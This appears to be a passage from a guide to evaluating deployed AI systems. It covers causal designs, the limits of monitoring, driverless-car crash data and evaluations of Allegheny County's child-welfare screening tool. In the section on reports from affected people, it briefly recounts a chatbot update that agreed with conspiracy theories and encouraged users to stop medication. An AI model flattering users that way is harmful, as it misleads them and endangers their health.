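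### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a benefits agency gives some of its offices a tool that helps staff process claims. In those offices, the average processing time falls from 30 to 24 days. In the offices without the tool, it falls from 31 to 28 days over the same months, perhaps because fewer people applied.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the tool | 30 days | 24 days | −6 days |
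| Offices without the tool | 31 days | 28 days | −3 days |
| **Difference** | | | **−3 days** |

The estimated effect is (24 − 30) − (28 − 31) = −3 days, half of what a before-and-after comparison would give. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which evaluators call the parallel trends assumption. The groups do not have to start at the same level.

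The agency can check this assumption by comparing how processing times changed in the two groups during the year before the tool was introduced. If they fell by one day in both groups, the assumption is plausible. If they fell by four days in the offices that later got the tool and by one day in the others, the tool may have had no effect. The assumption often fails when managers send a new tool to the offices with the worst backlogs, because offices tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without a new tool.

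A staggered roll-out gives evaluators several such comparisons, since they can use the sites still waiting to estimate the effect of the season or a new policy. Sixteen American community hospitals staggered their introduction of ePNa, software that uses the records of emergency patients with pneumonia to estimate their risk and advise on antibiotics and whether to admit them. The systematic review *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* reports the results for 6,848 patients. After adjustment, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 per cent lower with the software (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 51 per cent).

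That is a very large effect for the changes in care that came with it. Patients got their first antibiotic 8 minutes sooner on average, and the share of prescriptions that followed guidelines rose from 83.5 to 90.2 per cent. Doctors also sent more patients home, 47 per cent compared with 29 per cent before. The software may have helped them recognise who could safely leave, and later admissions did not rise significantly. But if doctors also began to diagnose pneumonia in milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the software saved no one, and the adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. The software probably reduced deaths, though perhaps by less than 38 per cent.

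### Regression discontinuity

Many AI systems act when a score crosses a cut-off, so evaluators can compare cases just on either side of it. The city's fraud software ranks claims, and investigators take the top 2,000. They investigate the household ranked 1,990 but not the one ranked 2,010, though the two scores barely differ. If 8 per cent of households just inside the cut-off miss a rent payment and 5 per cent of those just outside do, being investigated raises the rate of missed payments by about 3 percentage points.

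This estimate applies only near the cut-off, and it measures the effect of an investigation, which is only part of the software's effect. The comparison also fails if staff can move a case across the cut-off, for instance by editing a record to spare a family they know. An unusual number of cases just outside the cut-off would be a warning sign.

Scores that change over time cause a less obvious problem. In 2024, Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to evaluate an AI system that alerts hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. The system rescores patients throughout their stay, so the researchers used each patient's highest score. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, works out what can go wrong with using the highest score, but does not reassess the hospital's results.

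Suppose the system sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 60. One patient scores 61 and would have reached 75 without help, but the alert brings a doctor and her score falls. Because her highest score is 61, the analysis compares her with patients who peaked at 59 and never triggered an alert, although she was much sicker. This makes the alert look less useful than it was, or even harmful.

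If alerts only ever lower later scores, such patients pile up just above the cut-off, where evaluators can count them. Hait shows that in this case

bias = relative jump in the number of patients × difference in underlying risk

If there are 100 patients just above the cut-off for every 90 just below, the relative jump is 10 per cent. If the 10 extra patients' risk without an alert is 20 percentage points higher than that of patients just below, the bias is 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points.

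Counting patients can fail to reveal the problem if alerts lower some patients' scores and raise others', perhaps because closer monitoring picks up worse readings. In one of Hait's constructed examples, alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points and there is no jump in the number of patients, yet the estimated effect is a 1-point increase in risk. Hait has not shown that this happens in any real hospital.

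Using the first score avoids the problem, because no alert has affected it yet. Some patients who start below the cut-off will trigger an alert later, so evaluators divide the jump in outcomes at the cut-off by the jump in the share of patients who ever had an alert. This estimates the effect of an alert correctly if early and late alerts work equally well.

### Matching and synthetic control

Matching pairs each exposed case with an unexposed one that looks the same in the records. For the benefits chatbot, an evaluator might pair each client whose caseworker used it with a client of the same age, income and language whose caseworker did not. Records rarely show how diligent a caseworker is, so the two groups of caseworkers may still differ in diligence after matching. If clients of the caseworkers who used the chatbot were already enrolling at higher rates before it was introduced, the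 matching has failed. Matching is popular because it is easy to do after the event, but it is usually the weakest of these designs.

A synthetic control is useful when only one place has the system. To test whether the city's fraud software frightens people out of applying for housing benefit, evaluators could look for a mix of other cities whose applications tracked the city's own for several years before launch, say 50 per cent city A, 30 per cent city B and 20 per cent city C. If those cities later receive 10,000, 8,000 and 14,000 applications, the mix predicts

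0.5 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 8,000 + 0.2 × 14,000 = 10,200

applications. If the city receives 9,800, it has 400 fewer than predicted, or 3.9 per cent, which is more than the 3 per cent it had decided to accept. Before blaming the software, the evaluators should repeat the calculation for, say, 20 cities that never bought it. If six of those also miss their prediction by 4 per cent or more, the city's shortfall means little.

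### Theory-based methods

When no design offers a credible comparison, or the size of the effect is not what people most need to know, evaluators can use theory-based methods, which gather evidence to test each link in the theory of change. The UK government recommends considering these methods when AI is introduced alongside other changes, when the outcomes cannot be predicted, and when the aim is to learn how a system works and for whom.

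*Contribution analysis* collects evidence for and against each link in the causal chain and weighs other explanations, such as the website overhaul that preceded the chatbot in the guidance's example. The main danger is that evaluators look for support for their own theory, so they should write down beforehand what they would expect to find if the system had made no difference.

*Realist evaluation* tests statements of the form context + mechanism = outcome. In an office with enough investigators, a fraud flag from the software might prompt staff to check the file carefully and find more fraud. In an overstretched office, staff might treat the same flag as proof and accuse more honest people. A city with this evidence would have reason to hire investigators before expanding the software.

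*Outcome harvesting* starts from changes that people have noticed and traces them back to their causes. An evaluator might hear from advice charities that more clients are asking for help with paperwork, and then check whether letters from the fraud team are the reason. This method can find effects that are missing from the theory of change, but only if somebody notices them.

None of these methods measures the size of an effect, because none estimates the counterfactual. Interviews and computer logs may show that staff used a tool, that it drafted letters quickly and that the backlog then shrank, but this evidence would be consistent with an effect of either one day or five days. Asking the staff does not reliably establish the size of the effect either, as the Colorado trial showed.

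The methods work best alongside a comparison group. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil's risk of dropping out. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what the schools did. Even a perfect estimate of the effect on graduation would therefore not explain the result. If the effect was zero, the scores may have been wrong, teachers may have ignored them, or the extra help may not have worked.

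### Why monitoring is not an evaluation

Most deployers have no study of any kind, only routine records of errors, complaints and incidents. Suppose one system has had 12 incidents and another has had 5. The first sounds worse, but people used it two million times and the other half a million times:

12 ÷ 2,000,000 = 6 incidents per million uses

5 ÷ 500,000 = 10 incidents per million uses

The number of uses is the exposure, or the opportunity for something to go wrong. Even these rates do not show that the system with 12 incidents is safer. If both systems were equally safe, the less-used one would still have at least 5 of the 17 incidents about a quarter of the time by chance.

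Measuring an effect also requires comparing the rate with what would happen without the system. Both systems reduce harm if staff working without either would cause 20 incidents per million cases, but increase it if staff would cause only two.

Monitoring is still useful for detecting changes. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months while their models and alert thresholds stayed the same, so any change in their behaviour came from the conditions around them. A hospital needs to know about such changes quickly, but detecting them does not show whether patients are better off than they would be without the system.

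An audit of errors has the same limit. Robot Laura, which predicts when hospital patients in Brazil will deteriorate, had processed 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged as likely to die, 68 per cent of the men and 39 per cent of the women died. The system also missed a larger share of the deaths among younger women than among patients overall.

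The hospital needed the audit's findings, but the audit did not measure whether the alerts saved anyone. Successful alerts could even make the error figures look worse, because when a nurse responds to an alert and the patient survives, the alert counts as a false alarm in the record.

### Automated driving and the four mismatches

Driverless cars have produced some of the most detailed public records of any deployed AI system, but those records are easy to misread. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies four mismatches between the data that regulators and companies collect and the claims that people base on them: construct, exposure, domain, and capture and governance.

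A construct mismatch occurs when a study measures something other than what it claims to measure. Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report "disengagements", when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Ranking companies' safety by how rarely this happens can be misleading, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements, even though it may well be the most careful.

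California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not intend the reports to be used to compare companies, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The reports also exclude cars in commercial service, tests in other states and simulations. The DMV has now dropped the reporting requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights", as its *Final Statement of Reasons* puts it. Under the rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), companies must instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled.

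An exposure mismatch arises when a count has no denominator, such as miles driven. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. In an earlier summary, NHTSA warned that the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", partly because several reports can describe one crash.

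Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, voluntarily publishes its mileage. By December 2025, it had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million miles, or about 121 crashes. By June 2026, it had 0.67 per million over 271.3 million miles, or about 182 crashes. The number of crashes rose by half, but the rate fell slightly.

Studies without mileage data can still compare the kinds of crashes that cars have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company in the federal data. Such a comparison does not measure how often cars crash, so one kind of crash can make up a larger share even when it happens less often. For example, Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as human drivers, but they make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent in the human benchmark. Their share is higher because other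 kinds of crashes have fallen even further, including a 96 per cent reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The numerator and denominator of a rate also have to cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles, close to the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers. But the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California, so the similarity means very little.

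A domain mismatch means applying a result to conditions that the data do not cover. Waymo's figures come from five metropolitan areas with little snow, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which is a form of matching. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages.

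Capture and governance mismatches concern who records events and who controls the evidence. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned from social media that one of its cars had been in a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks earlier. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, while a driverless taxi records nearly everything.

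### What Waymo's own study can settle

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The gap for injuries is too large for the disputed choices to explain. Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

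*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers overall. They were also 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest models, which addresses the common objection that new cars are safer whoever drives them.

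An outside study reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, began with 736 crashes of several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024. The researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes overall, though the overall reduction in San Francisco was only 35 per cent.

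The institute chose its own method but had to get the mileage data from Waymo, whose website quotes an IIHS official under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best data also has the most to gain from a good result. They do not want to exclude operators, since that would often make a serious study impossible. Waymo reduces the problem by publishing the crash list, mileage and benchmarks so that others can redo the calculation.

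Waymo has much less data on the worst crashes. The 95 per cent reduction is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, so allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 per cent. The count could also rise, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Lin and colleagues point out that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

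The study also cannot show how safe other companies' cars are, or how Waymo's would perform in snow. It does not measure the effect on a city's total injuries either, because it assumes that an average human would otherwise have driven the same miles. Some passengers would instead have taken a bus or stayed at home. To estimate that effect, evaluators could compare changes in injuries between cities with and without driverless taxis, though the taxis may still be too small a share of traffic for the effect to show.

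The safety of other companies' driverless vehicles remains largely unknown because the companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Sharing it seems feasible. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, pooled mileage from several carmakers to study driver-assistance systems and got results consistent with earlier research, even though the carmakers collected the data differently.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret any data. It is a statement of what the evidence would have to look like to support the claim. The idea is still untested, but it is easy to apply to both driverless taxis and the city's fraud software:

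| What to specify | Driverless taxis | The city's fraud software |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and measure | Fewer injuries, measured by crashes with any reported injury | Few false accusations, measured by findings that a second reviewer overturns |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver | Completed investigations |
| Conditions | Surface streets in five named areas | Housing benefit claims in the pilot offices |
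| Recording | Company reports, compared with police records corrected for unreported crashes | The reviewer re-examines every fraud finding |
| Access and independence | The company supplies the mileage and outsiders can repeat the analysis | The city supplies scores and files, and outside researchers can publish |

### Reports from the people affected

All these methods except outcome harvesting measure outcomes that somebody thought of in advance. People who live with a system may notice effects that nobody anticipated. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI, whose own tests had not revealed the problem, withdrew the update about a week later.

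In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that this worked partly by luck, because the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. Examples of a fault that affects a few hundred benefit claimants would not spread. The paper proposes a permanent channel through which people report their experiences with a particular system. An organisation combines the reports to look for patterns, and when certain patterns appear, it takes action it decided on beforehand.

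American health agencies have long analysed reports of possible vaccine side effects together. After Covid-19 vaccinations began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysing the combined reports later showed that the raised risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single case could have revealed. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from analysing them together.

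Hospitals could use the same approach for software that writes up doctors' appointments. If many clinicians report the corrections they make, the hospital might find that the software tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn staff and ask the supplier for a fix.

Evaluators cannot calculate the rate of harm from reports alone, because most people who are harmed never report it and some groups report less than others. Suppose the city receives 20 complaints about its fraud software from people born in the country and 10 from people born abroad. If one in 10 of those harmed complains in the first group and one in 50 in the second, the software harmed 200 people born in the country and 500 born abroad. Evaluators can estimate the harm under a range of reporting rates, or contact a random sample of claimants to find out how many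 had the same problem but did not report it.

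## Child-welfare screening tools, assessed before use and evaluated after

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county had two ethicists assess the tool before launch and paid researchers at Stanford University to evaluate it afterwards. It published both the assessment and the evaluation, so readers can compare what the ethicists expected with what the researchers found.

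### From a hotline call to a score

The process begins when someone, such as a teacher, relative or police officer, reports a child to a hotline. State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, which include truancy and parents' drug use. The tool affects only neglect reports, which make up about four-fifths of the total.

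A call screener gathers the details and runs the tool, which uses county records on everyone named in the report, including past reports, court cases and time in jail. It scores every child in the household from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The tool therefore predicts a decision by the authorities, which is related to abuse but distinct from it.

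The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software selects "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and in an early study they overrode about a quarter of the defaults to investigate. The caseworker who then visits the home does not see the score.

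Before 2016, screeners could look up the same records but had no efficient way to read them all. According to the county, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones.

### What the ethicists expected

Dare and Gambrill (2017) reviewed the planned design in *Ethical Analysis*. They concluded that the county could ethically use the tool if it followed their recommendations, and that not using the most accurate method available would itself be an ethical problem. Their main argument was that staff were already deciding which families to investigate, and already making mistakes, so the county should ask whether the tool would lead to fewer mistakes.

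They expected that it would, with fewer families wrongly suspected and fewer children overlooked. Fewer false suspicions would also mean less stigma.

Race was a harder issue because Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have had contact with the child-welfare system, and a model trained on its records could reproduce any bias in them. Dare and Gambrill compared this with predictive policing, where past searches of young Black men can lead to more searches. They thought the tool was different because a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can assess the actual risk and offer help. This difference is reassuring only if families experience the visit as help.

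They recommended that the county:

- train staff to expect errors and to guard against seeing only what confirms the score
- restrict access to the scores
- keep its interventions supportive and as unintrusive as possible
- offer services that are known to work
- keep monitoring the tool, and not use it as a reason to cut staff

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) accepts most of Dare and Gambrill's analysis. The county trained screeners for three hours, restricted access to the scores, and commissioned two evaluations, one of the tool's effects and one of how staff introduced it. It dismissed concerns about consent and privacy because staff already had access to the same data. Dare and Gambrill had been more cautious and wanted rules for using information about relatives who had little to do with the child-welfare report.

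The county gave a weaker answer on services. It said its immediate concern was choosing the right children to investigate, and that for now it regarded the investigation itself as the intervention. But Dare and Gambrill had argued that the tool's burdens were justified only if families got effective help, so the county had postponed the question most important to their verdict.

The ethicists Dare and Gambrill cited research suggesting that home visits before the decision reduced racial disparities, because screeners who had to make the visit dismissed more reports about Black children. When the county launched the tool, it let staff make more visits at their own discretion but stopped requiring visits for children aged four to six, which is hard to reconcile with this research.

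Dare and Gambrill, who wrote the ethical review, both belonged to the consortium that won the contract in 2014, according to a report by the tool's developers in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The county nevertheless calls the review independent. The review's reasoning may still be sound, but an outsider might have questioned more forcefully whether to build the tool at all. None of the review's forecasts included a number or date, so the evaluators had to write their own hypotheses.

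### The first Stanford evaluation

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from January 2015 to July 2016 with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when an early rule prevented the tool from scoring many families. Because they could not randomise, they used an interrupted time series and a regression that adjusted for each child's age, race, household and risk score.

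They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as services for the family, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if no one reported the child again within that time.

| Outcome | Before | After | Adjusted change in percentage points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, as a share of children investigated | 42.9% | 46.6% | +2.9 (1.0 to 4.8) |
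| Accurate dismissals, as a share of children not investigated | 85.0% | 84.3% | −1.2 (−2.5 to 0.1) |
| Children investigated, as a share of those reported | 48.2% | 46.2% | −3.1 (−6.5 to 0.4) |

The evaluators estimated that about 24 more children a month had an accurate investigation. They also estimated that about 11 more a month had an inaccurate dismissal, though this increase could be due to chance. In the time series, the accuracy of investigations rose by 10.2 points at launch (interval 7.2 to 13.2), then fell part of the way back.

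Accurate dismissals fell most among children aged four to six, by 4.7 points in the time series (interval 1.4 to 8.1). Compulsory home visits had just ended for this age group, and the evaluators suggest that as the reason. If they are right, the evaluation measured the combined effect of the tool and a policy change that partly worked against it.

The estimated effect on workload depends on the method. The share of children investigated was lower after the launch, but it had already been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month, and it then stopped falling. If the earlier trend had continued, the share would have averaged about 6 points less than it did over the following 18 months. The regression therefore suggests that the tool slightly reduced investigations, while the time series suggests that it increased them. The decline could not have continued indefinitely, so the true effect may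 well lie between the two estimates. The evaluators had expected no substantial change.

They had also expected screeners to become more consistent with one another, since everyone would see the same score for the same family. They found no significant change among the 11 screeners who handled at least 350 reports in both periods, though 11 people were probably too few to reveal one. More worryingly, the raw figures show that these 11 diverged from their colleagues. Both groups investigated about 48 per cent of children before the launch, but afterwards the 11 investigated 53 per cent and their colleagues 36 per cent. The two groups may have handled different kinds of cases.

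The accuracy of investigations improved only for white children, rising from 43.0 to 49.5 per cent after adjustment, a gain of 6.5 points (interval 3.6 to 9.3). For Black children it stayed at about 45 per cent, with a change of −0.1 points (interval −2.7 to 2.6).

### The second phase and the change on race

The same researchers led a second phase, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* in September 2023. They compared the same pre-launch group of children with about 20,000 children from October 2019 to March 2021, and followed them for six months. This time they had a comparison group of children in abuse reports, whom the county had to investigate whatever their score.

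The share of neglect reports that the county investigated rose by 2 percentage points. Staff investigated reports about lower-risk children less often and those about higher-risk children substantially more often, as the designers had intended.

The county opens a case when it decides after an investigation that a family needs continuing services or supervision. Case openings fell by 20 per cent for neglect reports and by 18.4 per cent for abuse reports, the comparison group, so the county attributes the decline to other policies rather than to the tool. New reports within six months became less common after neglect reports and more common after abuse reports, which is better evidence of an effect.

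The county also suggests that the tool helped reduce removals of children from their homes. Removals fell significantly after neglect investigations (p < 0.001), while the fall after abuse investigations was smaller and not significant (p = 0.801). But this difference in significance does not show that removals fell by different amounts in the two groups, especially because the abuse group was much smaller. The pandemic also covered most of the later period.

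The results on race look much better in the second phase than in the first. The gap between Black and white children shrank by 32 per cent for investigations and 92 per cent for case openings, and disappeared for removals. Only the result for case openings was statistically significant.

The findings of the two phases differ mainly because the evaluators measured different things. In 2019 they calculated how many investigations of Black and white children were accurate. In 2023 they calculated how often each group went through an investigation, a case opening or a removal. In the 2019 figures, an investigated Black child was 2.5 percentage points more likely than an investigated white child to have further action or a new report before the launch, and 4.1 points less likely afterwards. This change means that Black families missed out on the improvement if the figures are read as a measure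 of accuracy, but that they no longer faced more intervention than white families if the figures are read as a measure of disparity.

The tool had also changed. Its second version, introduced in late 2018, no longer predicted new reports. At about the same time, the county added the default against investigating low-scoring families, and in October 2019 it extended that default to more of them. The evaluators used different statistical models and grouped reports made within 14 days of each other. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the choice of measure alone could explain much of the contrast.

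### Other studies of racial disparities in Allegheny

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) used 91,203 neglect reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare how outcomes changed for Black and white children after the tool's launch. For outcomes that follow an investigation, it also used abuse reports as a comparison group. The county did not commission the study and lists it as independent in its 2023 summary, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool.

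| Gap between Black and white children | Before the tool, in percentage points | Estimated reduction (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10.9 | 2.1 (0.8 to 3.4) |
| Investigation, at the same risk score | 5.9 | 2.7 (1.3 to 4.1) |
| Case opened after an investigation | 6.1 | 5.6 (2.1 to 9.1) |
| Removal within three months, among children investigated | 4.3 | 3.1 (0.9 to 5.3) |
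| Removal within three months, among all children reported | 3.6 | 1.6 (−0.1 to 3.3) |

The last two rows differ because the tool changes who gets investigated. If staff investigate more Black children who are unlikely to end up in care, the removal rate among investigated Black children falls even if the tool prevents no removals. The figure for all reported children avoids this problem, and it is smaller and less certain.

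The racial gap can also narrow without any reduction in intervention in Black families. At the highest scores, the gap in investigations fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points, and the tool appears to have done this largely by increasing investigations of white children. The gap in case openings closed mainly because more investigations of white families ended with an open case. Rittenhouse and colleagues do not claim that these changes left children better off.

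Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reached less favourable conclusions, according to Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool flagged 32.5 per cent of reported Black children for "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 per cent of white children. Staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. If the scores alone had determined who was investigated, and the total number of children investigated had stayed the same, two-thirds of the Black children and about half of all the others would have been investigated.

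County officials did not dispute the figures but called this scenario hypothetical, because staff make the decisions. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found that staff reduced the disparity in the scores, and that the share of Black families investigated was no different after the launch.

These results are compatible with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. The Carnegie Mellon team compared the algorithm alone with staff who used it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff before and after they had it. Staff using the algorithm could be less biased than either staff or the algorithm alone. But the reduction in the disparity in investigation rates looks uncertain. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers that had found no statistically significant effect on that disparity.

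A technical fault that for more than two years sometimes displayed wrong scores provided some evidence about human oversight. Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a study of the first year, which found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The screeners evidently used other information. The county also cites interviews in which screeners said they did not know how the tool worked, and some said they felt pressure to follow it.

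### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in a Colorado county, which Allegheny officials identify as Larimer County. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial included 4,681 families. For a randomly chosen set of them, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of decisions about these families. They were free to ignore it, and no score triggered a default decision.

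The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which do not depend on what the child-welfare agency or the neighbours think of a family. Children in cases where the tool was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group. An index of harm, combining several signs of abuse and neglect in the hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This average change was small, but it was concentrated among the children who suffered the most harm.

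The teams shifted investigations towards children who later turned out to be at greater risk of harm, whatever their score, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. From notes of the teams' discussions, Grimon and Mills conclude that the tool saved the teams from searching through a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. They also estimate that requiring teams to investigate above a certain score would have produced worse results. This estimate is a reason to doubt Allegheny's defaults, which nobody has tested separately from the score.

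The results on race are weaker. Teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable rise in harm. Differences in harm between racial groups halved, but this was not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the sample was Black. Allegheny's 2023 summary, citing an earlier version of the paper, had listed a 56 per cent reduction in Colorado's racial gap in hospital admissions as significant.

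This is by far the best evidence that such a tool can protect children, because the researchers randomised access to it and measured injuries. They pre-registered the experiment, and Vaithianathan, whose team developed the tool, is not an author. But the result comes from one county, where the tool used only child-welfare records, while Allegheny's also uses data from courts and jails. Covid disrupted the other trial that Grimon and Mills discuss, of a similar tool in a different agency, and left it too small to measure effects on children.

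### Forecasts and results

| Forecast before the results | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| The tool leads to fewer errors than staff make alone (Dare and Gambrill) | Partly supported in Allegheny: more accurate investigations, possibly slightly less accurate dismissals |
| Biased records do little harm, because a high score leads to a closer look and to help (Dare and Gambrill) | Racial gaps narrowed in later studies. **Never tested:** whether families got help or an unnecessary intrusion |
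| Better targeting reduces stigma (Dare and Gambrill) | **Never tested** |
| Benefits to families outweigh the burdens, given effective services (Dare and Gambrill) | **Never tested in Allegheny.** Fewer injuries in the Colorado trial, which did not measure the burden on parents |
| Investigations stay at about the same level (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince) | Unclear in 2019; up by 2 points in 2023 |
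| Screeners become more consistent (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince) | No detectable change among 11 screeners |

The untested forecasts mostly concern what happens to parents. Starting before the launch, evaluators could have surveyed a sample of families after an investigation and asked whether they felt accused and whether they received anything useful. The evaluations probably relied on case openings and new reports because county databases already record them.

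### The dispute over using the tool at all

Critics have reason to be wary of the evidence because of who produced it. The county paid for the Stanford evaluation, two of the tool's developers wrote the most detailed study of race, and the ethicists had joined the developers' original bid. But the evaluators published results that were awkward for the county, including the lack of improvement for Black children. The county also gave its data to the Carnegie Mellon researchers, who used them to criticise the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) says the evaluation helped bring about the second version.

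A second report about a child is also a poor measure of safety. It may mean that the child is in danger, or only that a neighbour is watching closely. The county stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse, yet both phases of the Stanford evaluation used them as an outcome. In 2019, a new report counted as evidence that it had been right to investigate the earlier one, or wrong to dismiss it. Removal from the home is more serious, but it depends on the judgement of the same agency and the courts. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by using hospital records, and Allegheny could do the same.

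None of these measures counts an investigation as a harm. A caseworker comes to the home, may question teachers and relatives, and can start a process that ends with the children in care. In the first evaluation, 53 per cent of the children investigated while the tool was in use had no further action and no new report within 60 days. Some of those visits may have reassured everybody, but many families presumably went through a frightening experience for nothing. The county replies that the tool is partly meant to spare low-risk families, and results from the second phase suggest that it does, although slightly more families were investigated in total.

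The families cannot find out what part the tool played, because the county does not tell them their scores. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that disclosure might discourage parents from seeking services. That is a risk, since the tool uses records of public services. But withholding scores also prevents parents from pointing out errors in the records behind them. Officials in Larimer County said they would share scores if they adopted their tool, because they considered it unethical not to.

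Some people would object to the practice even if its results improved. The county's 2024 review describes discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, whose comments were mostly negative. They saw the tool as an extension of surveillance and said the money would do more good if it went to families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that these concerns "did not appear justified", and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

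That reply only partly answers the objection. The Stanford evaluation and the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues compare how the hotline performs with and without the tool, as Dare and Gambrill recommended. This is the right comparison for an official who has to run the hotline now, but it cannot show whether the county should spend less on investigating poor families and more on supporting them. A favourable evaluation can also make the existing system seem less open to question than it is. Spending more on support is a plausible alternative, as Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment. An evaluator could test it by comparing cash payments with investigations for families at similar risk, but no study of the Allegheny tool has done so.

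Other governments have decided against such tools. New Zealand abandoned a plan to predict abuse, and California dropped a proposed tool after developing a prototype. Oregon stopped using a tool modelled on Allegheny's in 2022. By then, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, at least 26 states had considered such tools and at least 11 had used them.

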